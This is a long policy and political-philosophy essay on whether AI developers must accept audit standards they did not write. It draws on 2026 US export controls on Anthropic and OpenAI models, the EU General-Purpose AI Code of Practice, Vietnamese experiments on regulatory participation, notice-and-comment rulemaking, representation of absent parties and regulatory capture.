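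Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of the cause. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose version Rozenshtein summarises, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a similar complaint from a senior official. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was narrow, that other public models could find the same software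 weaknesses, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

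OpenAI had restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". When the company announced a wider release in July, a White House official denied having cleared it: "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

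Officials finished the framework at the start of August and presented it to leading companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it.

The companies knew more than outsiders about what they were agreeing to, because officials planned to give the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Reports conflict about how long the companies had to consider it. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that they had yet to see any details. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, but people briefed on it told Axios that it doesn't clearly define the term (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). The threshold is also classified, so a company could agree to an examination without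 knowing which of its future models would need one.

Companies outside the meeting were worse off, though they could still refuse to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Officials had still not published the text in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unanswered questions which models it covers and who has access to it.

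**Did they have a real alternative?** Philosophers often distinguish a threat from an offer by asking what the other person was already entitled to. A robber who demands your money or your life is threatening you, because you were entitled to keep both. A prosecutor who offers a shorter sentence for a guilty plea is making an offer, if the charge is sound. Locke thought that a promise made at knifepoint binds nobody. Hobbes disagreed, at least for people without a government, and thought that a captive who promises a ransom has to pay it. Few people today would agree with him that such a promise proves the captor had authority.

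If the June order was lawful and proportionate, Anthropic's later undertakings resemble a settlement with a regulator and are binding; otherwise they are closer to a ransom. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible, but notes that the government had not published its legal basis and had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it. Anthropic's agreement can't resolve these questions, because it counts only if the order was legitimate.

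OpenAI's case is harder because nobody had ordered it to do anything. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's article for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the June controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. But Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. OpenAI had also been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its limited launch, so it had started cooperating before the order against Anthropic. Still, by Sacks's own account, the controls came after Anthropic refused a request. OpenAI therefore had good reason to fear that refusing would hurt it, whether or not anyone intended a threat.

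The companies' consent to being examined looks fairly genuine. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) cites nearly two years of earlier cooperation with the government on testing. Their consent to the standard is weaker, because they could not see all of it. Their consent to the consequences is the most doubtful. OpenAI objected to the restrictions even as it accepted them. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but he wanted outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions, so his argument was not consent to a block without those safeguards.

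Conner and Rozenshtein both want Congress to set proper rules for such restrictions. Anthropic has likewise asked for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". Such a law would bind every developer, whether or not it agreed.

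## Participation: being heard, having a vote and holding a veto

A law can bind developers without their agreement and still give them a part in writing it. The size of that part matters because developers who were never consulted have a different complaint from those who were outvoted, and a good answer to one complaint may not answer the other.

### What a developer can have

Voice is a chance to give views and evidence to the people drafting a standard while they can still change it, with some assurance that they will consider what they hear. A vote is a share in the decision itself. A veto is the power to block a standard even if everyone else supports it.

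Suppose a committee of ten is drafting a rule that an outside laboratory must test each model before release. Larkfield, an AI developer, would prefer testing after release. If Larkfield only has a right to be heard, it can explain its reasons, but the committee decides. If it has one of the ten seats, it can vote against the rule but may lose nine to one. If it has a veto, it can block the rule even when the other nine members support it.

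In practice these forms overlap. If the rule needs seven votes and developers hold four seats, the developers together have a veto that none of them has alone. And a company whose engineers are the only people who can run the tests may get its way just by speaking, because the drafters need its help.

The differences between being heard, having a vote and holding a veto matter to premise 2 of the authorship objection (that the developer neither wrote nor accepted the standard). A company that could have vetoed a standard and let it pass has accepted it. One that joined a standards body knowing that the majority decides has accepted the procedure, and usually the result. But a company that commented on a draft and lost the argument can still truthfully say that it neither wrote nor accepted the final text. So being heard doesn't make premise 2 false. At most, it makes it fairer to hold a company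 to a standard it didn't accept.

### Why let the audited party take part?

The most obvious reason to involve developers is that they know things the drafters don't. In *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers*, Malesky and Taussig (2019) tested whether firms' knowledge improves a rule. They showed 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City real changes to a Vietnamese rule on chemical safety. Some changes came from other firms' comments and the rest from the usual drafting process, which relies on officials and experts. Even when the managers didn't know where a change came from, they were 21% more likely to favour it if firms had suggested it. This happened mainly when the researchers asked them to think about workers' safety rather than business success, which suggests the firms had made the rule more workable and not merely cheaper.

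The managers were not neutral judges, though, and the same researchers found that small firms often used their comments to ask for exemptions. Drafters therefore need to learn from firms while remaining free to refuse their requests. Letting firms comment on the standards allows both, but giving them a veto would take away the freedom to refuse.

Another reason to hear from developers is that they can find errors early. Larkfield might notice that a duty to "test every model" covers the hundreds of small experimental models that its engineers train and delete within a week. Fixing this means changing a sentence in a draft, but it may take a year once the rule is in force. A vote does little to catch such errors because it usually comes at the end, when the text is settled.

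Respect is a different kind of reason for participation. Someone who asks for your view before imposing a rule on you, and explains the decision afterwards, treats you as a person who can follow reasons. Larkfield's owners and staff have a claim to this, even if the company itself does not, but the people at risk from its models have the same claim. If respect requires votes, it requires them for everyone affected, and Larkfield would have very few of the votes. Respect certainly can't require a veto for Larkfield alone.

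The last reason is that people may comply more readily with rules they helped to make, which might support giving developers a vote. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had students play a game in which each could gain by not cooperating with the other. A penalty for not cooperating produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it by vote than when a computer had imposed it. A company with a veto would also comply with the rules, but only because it would block any rule it didn't intend to follow.

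Without a veto, Larkfield risks having its objections ignored and being ruined by the resulting rule. It could therefore argue that a voice is worthless unless it comes with a veto. But a duty to answer serious objections, enforced by a court, provides much of the protection without letting Larkfield block a sensible rule. The four reasons together don't justify a veto either, because drafters can listen to Larkfield carefully and still disagree.

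### An experiment on 1,200 Vietnamese firms

The best evidence on compliance comes from a field experiment in Vietnam, reported by Malesky and Taussig in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*. Since 2008 Vietnamese law has required ministries to post draft regulations for at least 60 days of public comment, but ministries have often ignored this requirement. Firms' compliance with the finished rules is also poor. J-PAL, a research network that supports such experiments, reports in its summary, *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, that the labour ministry estimated fewer than one firm in ten followed the rules on worker safety.

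The ministry was drafting a rule to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. The draft would require firms, for example, to store apart any chemicals that could react together, to put washing facilities near the work area and to keep welding at least 20 metres from a storehouse (later changed to 15). The researchers started with 18,701 firms on a tax register, most of which were defunct or in the wrong business. They confirmed that 2,635 firms in and around Hanoi worked with chemicals, and 1,200 of these agreed to take part.

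Between October 2014 and January 2015, teams from the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government, visited every firm. The researchers had randomly assigned the firms to three groups. The control group watched a video about the chamber's general efforts to consult businesses. The information group received the draft rule, a summary of 11 demanding clauses and a video explaining them. The participation group received the same materials, and the teams also asked these firms what each clause would cost and how to improve it. The chamber passed their comments to the drafting committee.

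About 13 months later, the chamber offered every firm a free visit from an experienced chemical safety auditor, who would advise on the rule while judging how far the firm already followed it. The auditors didn't know which group a firm belonged to. By then, about 30% of the firms in each group had closed, moved, changed business or declined a second visit.

| | Control | Information only | Information and a chance to comment |
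| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms at the start | 388 | 295 | 517 |
| Firms at the second visit | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft rule | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Average share of relevant clauses met | 36% | 35% | 40% |

The researchers measured firms' opinions of the regulator by asking whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 73.4% in the participation group. It also rose in the other two groups combined, from 52.4% to 69.2%, possibly because all the firms had friendly dealings with the chamber. The chance to comment therefore accounts for an extra 6.8 percentage points, a modest effect on a single survey question.

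The invitation also made firms more willing to admit the auditors. Of the firms that answered the second survey, 38% then refused to let the auditor see their factory or warehouse. Firms invited to comment were roughly 8 to 10 percentage points more likely than the others to let the auditor in. Information alone made no difference, even though it more than doubled the share of firms that had heard of the rule. This result is fairly convincing because it measures what firms did rather than what they said, although the researchers did not list it as an outcome in the plan they registered beforehand.

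After adjusting for differences such as size and industry, Malesky and Taussig estimate that the chance to comment raised compliance by 5.5 percentage points. But they counted a firm that turned the auditor away as breaking every clause. Firms that admitted auditors met 61% of the clauses on average, so if the invitation to comment persuaded another nine firms in every hundred to admit them, the average would rise by 0.09 × 61, or about 5.5 points, even if no firm changed its practices. The researchers' own checks show that the effect disappears if the firms that refused were about as compliant as those that agreed. In districts where nearly every firm admitted the auditor, the estimate was of similar size, but there were too few firms to rule out chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that asking for comments makes firms more willing to admit auditors, but weaker evidence that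 it makes factories safer.

Only 28% of the firms given a chance to comment said anything specific enough to be useful, and firms' comments led directly to changes in just three cases. Yet the effects did not shrink when the researchers left out the firms with useful comments. The effects seem to have come from being invited to comment rather than from getting a clause changed.

A laboratory study suggests that such effects may fade. Morgan, Mason and Shupp, in *Do Open Comment Processes Increase Regulatory Compliance*, found that people who could comment but not vote broke fewer rules, and less severely, but that their compliance also declined faster. The Vietnamese firms' greater openness, however, lasted at least a year.

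### When nobody listens

Inviting firms to take part can also make them less likely to comply. In *The danger of not listening to firms*, Malesky and Taussig (2017) found that taking part made Vietnamese firms more likely to comply only if they thought the government responded to their input. Firms that took part and saw no response were less likely to comply than firms that had not taken part.

An earlier survey of about 8,000 Vietnamese firms suggests how large this effect is. In *The Vietnam Provincial Competitiveness Index 2013*, Malesky compared the share of their workers who had formal contracts, which the labour code required. Firms that had commented on a draft regulation and received no reply reported a share about 3 percentage points lower than similar firms that had never commented. Firms that received a reply reported a share about 5 points higher than firms whose comments went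 unanswered. These are correlations in self-reported data. A firm on bad terms with officials might both break the labour code and have its comments ignored, without one causing the other.

The invited firms in the experiment responded well even though few comments changed anything. This may be partly because each of them received a report on how the draft had changed, with replies to some of the comments. The report can't explain the results by itself, since the researchers also sent it to 97 firms in the information group, where it had no detectable effect. The experiment had no group of firms that were asked for their views but sent no report, so it leaves open how much the replies mattered.

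People may value being heard even when it can't change the outcome. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion of the target before the experimenter fixed it, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards knew the target was final, but they still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did.

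This does not quite contradict the Vietnamese findings. The students who spoke late knew that they were too late, whereas a firm that comments on an open draft expects somebody to read its comments and is disappointed when it gets no response. The practical lesson for a regulator is to say honestly which questions are still open. The result is also slightly alarming because it suggests that an authority could make its procedures seem fairer by collecting opinions it does not intend to use.

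All this evidence is about perceived legitimacy and compliance, and neither establishes a right to take part. If being heard makes firms readier to admit auditors, a regulator has a good reason to hear them, but that doesn't give firms a right to be heard. Similarly, Vietnam's one-party government did not gain a stronger right to rule because several hundred managers came to think more highly of its officials. If developers have a right to be heard, it must rest on respect for the people a rule affects, and it would exist even if hearing them did nothing for compliance.

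### From chemical stores to AI companies

Most of the differences between Vietnamese chemical users and a few powerful AI companies weaken the comparison. The experiment worked best on small and medium-sized firms, which Vietnamese officials seldom consult. Google and OpenAI employ people to talk to governments, so one more invitation is unlikely to change their view of regulators much. It might mean more to a small developer that has never met a regulator.

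The Vietnamese firms also had a stake in safety, because their owners often worked on site and a fire would have destroyed their own stock. Malesky and Taussig warn that participation may do less for rules that mainly protect outsiders, and a rule about AI-assisted weapons fits that description fairly well. The auditors in Vietnam also offered free advice and promised not to report what they saw, whereas firms would need to trust an auditor much more if its findings could lead to a penalty.

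Large companies also divide up the work. The chamber's teams insisted on seeing the chief executive and did so 64% of the time, so the person who gave an opinion was often the one who later decided whether to allow access. At a large AI developer, the lawyer who comments on a draft and the engineer who hands over the test logs may never have met.

The small number of leading AI developers is a further problem. Among a dozen, a rise of nine percentage points in the chance of cooperating amounts to about one company, too small a difference to distinguish from luck. One AI company among twelve can also reasonably expect to rewrite a regulation, unlike one chemical firm among 517. Responsiveness is therefore riskier in AI, because concessions that please the biggest developers could make the standard ineffective (see the section on representation).

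The harm from pretending to listen probably does carry over to companies. A company with a large legal department will compare the drafts line by line and know which of its comments were ignored.

### The European code that Meta would not sign

The European Union consulted AI developers on the Code of Practice that accompanies its AI Act. The Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models in broad terms, and the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain how to meet them. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, which announced the final text in July 2025, credits the code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders including developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Participants could comment on three drafts, and developers also had separate workshops with the experts who led the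 drafting.

The developers thus had ample opportunity to comment on the text but no vote on it. Because the Code is voluntary, they could refuse to sign, which gave each of them something like a veto over its own participation. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told them, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Eight days after the Code was published, Meta announced that it would not sign.

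Most large Western AI developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

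Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave the company's reasons on LinkedIn. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, that its measures went far beyond the Act, and that it would hold back advanced AI in Europe. xAI said it supported the safety chapter, but it objected that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Google signed despite similar worries about slowing European AI and exposing trade secrets.

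Both refusers objected to what the Code required, and Kaplan also objected that its drafters had exceeded their brief. Neither cited a lack of consultation. If Kaplan was right, Meta had a good reason not to sign, because a voluntary code can't enlarge a company's legal duties. Meta does not refuse codes on principle. De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that it had accepted a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations signed that code, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). In September 2026 Meta also joined a White House commitment that centres on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

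Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, whether or not the developer signed the Code.

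Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that the Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some documentation duties, and that in October Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of its new model, Muse Wonder. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it would probably not help Meta with its most capable ones.

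Signing the Code changes how a developer proves that it complies with the Act. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, which means less paperwork and more predictability for them (European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)). Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code, so they can still be heard after the drafting has ended. A developer that did not sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything the Code covers.

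An auditor may therefore hold Meta to the Act, which elected legislators passed, but not to the Code itself. If Meta used a different testing method that met the Act's requirements equally well, an auditor who failed Meta for departing from the Code would be imposing a standard that Meta had declined and that the law does not require.

This distinction may prove hard to keep. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a developer that hasn't signed the Code could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, but warns that such a developer may face more requests for information. The Code could therefore become the standard even for companies that rejected it. It will remain voluntary if the Commission judges good alternatives on their merits, because signing will then only have made the paperwork easier. If officials reject whatever doesn't look like the Code, Meta will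 have gained nothing by refusing to sign, and its complaint will be fair.

### A hearing for everyone and a veto for no one

American agencies hear people more formally, through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, let anyone submit written comments, consider them, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts expect the agency to answer significant objections and can strike down the rule if it doesn't.

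Commenting on a rule is different from voting on it. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2017 to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, it received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. That many fake votes would have ruined an election, but the fake comments did less damage because a million copies of one letter contain no more argument than a single copy.

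The duty to give reasons has some force. In 1983 the insurer State Farm and others persuaded the Supreme Court that the government had acted arbitrarily by dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without properly explaining why it rejected airbags. The government remained free to reach the same decision with better reasons. Taussig and Malesky, in *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries*, add that failures to follow the procedure considerably hindered a later administration's attempts to deregulate. So besides protecting companies from careless rules, the procedure can protect the public when the government repeals a rule carelessly.

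The reasons for participation support something close to this procedure. Larkfield could point out that a testing rule covers models its engineers delete within a week, the agency would have to address the point, and a court could check that it had. The neighbours of the chemical plant could use the same procedure, but they would find it harder because they probably can't pay specialists to write two hundred pages, as Larkfield can. Moving the process online makes commenting easier, but Taussig and Malesky doubt that people who type into a web form feel as well heard as the managers in Vietnam who met a visitor in person.

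### The company that stayed away

Suppose the authority that drafted the rule requiring outside tests every six months sent Larkfield the full text and gave it 60 days to comment, but Larkfield didn't reply. Two years later an auditor finds an eight-month gap between tests, and Larkfield protests that it had no part in writing the rule.

Larkfield can no longer complain that nobody heard it, because it ignored the invitation to participate. If ignoring an invitation could invalidate a standard, every developer that disliked a draft would veto it by staying silent.

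Larkfield can still object on other grounds, arguing that the authority had no power to set the interval, that six months is a foolish choice, or that the auditor miscounted. Similarly, someone who skips a residents' meeting can't object that it went ahead without her, but she can object if it voted to sell her car. Larkfield's silence wasn't tacit consent either. Premise 2 is still true of a company that stayed away, as it is of one that commented and lost.

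A developer that declines an invitation to comment gives something up only if the invitation was genuine. Sixty days may be plenty for Larkfield but far too short for a developer with nine employees and no lawyer. If the authority had already settled the text, it was not offering a hearing, and a company that declined to take part gave up nothing.

Larkfield's lawyers might also have advised it not to comment, because commenting could look like consent. Drafters can easily remove this worry by stating in the invitation that comments don't imply agreement with the result. A developer that still chooses not to comment can fairly be expected to accept the consequences. This doesn't apply to a start-up founded a year after the deadline, because it had no chance to comment.

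## Representation: who speaks for absent developers and for the public

Some start-ups are founded too late to comment when officials draft a standard. A small developer may have nobody to spare for the meetings, and a foreign one may never hear about them. These companies have a part in the drafting only if someone else speaks for them. The same is true of nearly all of the public, who also never agreed to the risks.

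### What makes someone a representative

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examines two common definitions of a representative. One is someone whom others have authorised to act for them, as a client authorises a lawyer. The other is someone who has to answer to those they represent afterwards, as a politician does at the next election. Pitkin thought both were incomplete because they cover only how representation begins or ends, not what a representative should do in between. Her own view is roughly that representatives must act in the interests of the people they represent and respond to what those people want.

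Suppose an AI start-up opens in 2029, two years after a public authority drafted its rule on outside tests. The start-up can't have authorised anyone to speak for it during the drafting, because it didn't exist yet. But it can still hold the drafters to account by asking them to justify the rule and pressing for a change. This will only help much if the authority reviews the rule regularly and has to answer newcomers as well as the companies it originally consulted.

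The drafters could also have protected some of Osier's interests without knowing it would exist, because any small newcomer will want tests it can afford and instructions it can follow without a legal department. But the drafters could hardly have guessed that Osier would build its models in a way that makes the required test meaningless.

### Trade bodies and larger rivals

A trade body is the obvious candidate to speak for developers that can't attend, because its members have authorised it and can leave if it serves them badly. But it has no authority from companies that never joined, and its members may disagree with each other.

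In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813, the California bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs), in a letter that lists OpenAI as a member. The association called the scheme premature and recommended risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves, to avoid "the concerns caused by third-party audits". Yet OpenAI had publicly supported Illinois's compulsory audits, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, and it also backs the FRONTIER Act.

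These positions are just about compatible, because a company can support one audit law and oppose another. But a legislator who read only the letter would not learn that one of the alliance's best-known members supports compulsory audits. Even if the alliance had endorsed SB 813, that would not have counted as OpenAI's acceptance, since a company that joins a trade body normally authorises it to lobby on the company's behalf but not to make commitments for it. A trade body can therefore speak for a developer without making premise 2 of the authorship objection (that the developer neither wrote nor accepted the standard) false.

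A larger rival is a worse representative, although it may know more about the technology. Larkfield and Osier both want clear definitions and auditors who keep company information confidential, so Larkfield can speak for both on those points. But their interests differ on cost. An audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.04% of Larkfield's $5 billion revenue but 20% of Osier's $10 million. Larkfield might even welcome a more expensive audit, because it would keep companies like Osier out of the market.

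Illinois legislators exempted companies with revenue of $500 million or less, which protected small developers' interests without involving any of them in writing the law. An exemption like this is less useful to a foreign developer with large sales, which has to comply but may have had nobody to represent it.

### Everyone affected, or everyone coerced

Including every absent developer in writing an audit standard would still leave out the public. Political philosophers have proposed two main principles for deciding who is owed a say, and they lead to different conclusions for such a standard.

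Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), starts from the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. He then points out that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the decision is, and that depends on who makes it. He argues that the solution is to include everyone whom any available option might affect, which for most large decisions is nearly everyone in the world.

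An audit standard for a general-purpose model can easily affect people far outside the company that built it. A lax standard might expose hospital patients abroad to a cyberattack, and a strict one might make other patients wait longer for a medicine that the model would have helped to find. Goodin's principle entitles all these people to a say in the standard, along with Larkfield's owners and staff, who are a tiny minority of those affected.

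Larkfield wouldn't gain much by arguing that its people have more at stake than a patient who faces a remote risk. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Suppose Larkfield has 5,000 owners and employees, each with a hundred times the stake of an outsider, and the standard affects 10 million outsiders. Under this principle, Larkfield's people would have 500,000 shares of the decision out of 10.5 million, or just under 5%.

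The public is too large to sit on a committee, so someone has to speak for it as well. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that the public for a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it. One way to represent the public is to consult some of its members, as Anthropic did when it recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. Cohen and Suzor worry about such exercises generally, because the participants often have neither a mandate to speak for absent people nor the knowledge to do it well.

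They therefore want the public to be able to challenge decisions as well as take part in making them. This requires groups that can organise, institutions that check one another, and information that doesn't come from the companies. In Pitkin's terms, they rely less on authorisation and more on accountability, which seems right for a public whose members nobody can list in advance.

The other principle gives a say to everyone a decision subjects to coercion. Arash Abizadeh defends a version of it in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argues that coercion replaces a person's choices with someone else's, so a state that respects people's autonomy has to justify its coercion to them, which it can do only by letting them take part in the decision. He concludes that foreigners are owed a say in a country's border controls, because border guards use force against them too.

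Developers have a much stronger claim than hospital patients on this principle, because Illinois can penalise a developer that fails to hire an auditor but won't penalise patients. A foreign developer that sells in the state has the same claim as a local one, and so does a start-up once the law applies to it. A campaign group that publishes a scorecard coerces nobody, so it owes developers no say in the criteria, even though a bad grade may affect them a good deal.

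But Abizadeh's argument is about people's autonomy, so the claim belongs to a developer's owners and staff more than to the company. The law also coerces other people. If Larkfield's model runs a chemical plant and a frightened neighbour climbs the fence to switch the model off, the police will arrest the neighbour. A standard that determines when the model may run also determines when the police will keep the neighbours away from it, so the neighbours are subject to the standard too, though less directly.

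Neither principle entitles developers to write a standard alone. Goodin's gives them a very small share in the decision, and Abizadeh's gives them a larger one. Even the larger share is not a right to decide without others, just as foreigners who are owed a say in border policy are not entitled to write it themselves.

### The reverse objection

People at risk can turn the authorship objection around and argue that a standard loses legitimacy because developers wrote it:

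1. A party to a dispute should not decide it.
2. Whoever writes the rule for settling a dispute has decided much of it.
3. How much risk a developer may impose on other people is a dispute between the developer and those people.
4. So a standard that developers wrote alone can't settle how much risk those people have to accept.

Developers are still bound by their own promises. An auditor can find that Larkfield broke its framework, and Larkfield can't excuse the breach by saying it was biased when it wrote the framework. But if Larkfield passes an audit against its own framework, that gives the neighbours no reason to put up with the risk.

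This problem is usually called capture, in which a rule-making process serves the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation, which operates mainly for their benefit. A captured standard can be too lax, which harms the public. It can also be so strict that only the largest companies can afford to comply, which harms their smaller rivals. Outsiders might see that strictness as admirable caution.

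A famous American case concerns harm to rivals. In 1935 Congress put a 15% tax on coal and refunded 90% of it to producers that accepted an industry code. If producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half of the miners, those hours bound every producer that had accepted the code. James Carter, the president of a coal company, sued to stop his own company from accepting it.

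The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). It called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of their competitors. The Court soon abandoned its other holding, that Congress had no power over miners' hours and wages, but its objection to letting companies regulate their rivals has lasted.

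The same rule for AI would be worse for small developers. If developers with two-thirds of the industry's revenue could set the audit standard for everyone, three or four companies could probably do it without consulting the rest.

Four years later the Court accepted a revised coal law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a public commission could approve, reject or change them. So the companies could help write the rules as long as a public body itself made the decision. If the commission had simply approved every price the boards proposed, the competitors would have been no better off than Carter.

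### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union relies on a similar arrangement for its AI Act. In June 2021 two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft AI standards. The standards it is writing for the Act cover matters such as data quality and human oversight in high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. (The Code of Practice deals with general-purpose models.) A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

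About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. They included representatives of consumers, small businesses and trade unions, ETUC among them.

But companies have more seats than anyone else. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and classed 55% of them as coming from companies or consultancies. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) names Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google among the corporations pushing for permissive standards, and says that civil society and independent experts are outnumbered. The group also looked at three of the national bodies that work on AI standards. Euronews (2025) reported that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the French body,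 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one.

These figures come from critics of the industry, and counting seats is a crude measure of influence. A consultant may have no AI companies as clients, and one well-prepared consumer advocate can change a clause. But a company that pays an engineer to attend every meeting probably has more influence than its one seat suggests.

Attendance mattered even more after October 2025. The drafts were running late, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. This was a reasonable way to meet a deadline, but already-active experts tend to be those whose employers can pay for years of meetings, and a developer founded that autumn could not have had such an expert.

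The companies don't have the final say. Since 2022, EU law has allowed only national standards bodies to make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission then assesses the result and, as it told the campaigners, will recognise a standard only if it properly covers what the Act requires. This review resembles the commission in the second coal case. Its value depends on whether officials know enough to notice a weak clause in several hundred pages of technical text. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, has warned that standard-setters tend to prescribe processes more than outcomes, so a system could meet every process requirement and still discriminate.

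### Tests that take the place of standards

Companies can shape what auditors look for without joining a standards committee. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, distinguish standards, which experts agree on through a recognised procedure, from evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Most industries agree on a standard first and then test products against it, but in AI the test often comes first and takes the standard's place.

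AI companies design many of these tests and use the results to advertise their models. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they were standards, which gives the tests an authority they haven't earned through deliberation. New tests appear constantly, and there is little agreement about which are good, so a company can pick the ones that suit it.

Designing a test also involves choices that aren't technical, such as whose safety counts, which capabilities matter and which languages to cover. If Larkfield wrote a test for dangerous advice and ran it only in English, the result would be weak evidence of the risk to people who use the model in Hindi. Larkfield's engineers might not have thought of the choice of language as a decision about anybody's rights.

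Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on company statements, policy documents and earlier scholarship. These show how people justify using evaluations, but not how far any particular company has shaped a rule in its own favour. Their remedy is sensible even if companies have less influence than they fear. They want policymakers to agree on meaningful standards before anyone designs the tests, and to make sure the public interest is represented at both stages.

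### What only developers know

Developers have a strong reply, which is that a committee that lacks their expertise may write a standard that is impossible to meet or easy to cheat. Abdu and Jacobs themselves note that many of the technical experts work in industry rather than government. Like the evidence from Vietnam, this is a reason to question developers closely, but not to let them decide what the standard says.

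Officials also need to know whether the answers are true. If Larkfield says a safer test is impossible, officials may have no way to check. Inviting its competitors helps, because a rival that already runs the test has a reason to say so. But competitors probably won't contradict each other when they all want the same thing, such as cheaper audits. In those cases, safety researchers outside the companies are more useful, especially if auditors have let them see how past tests went.

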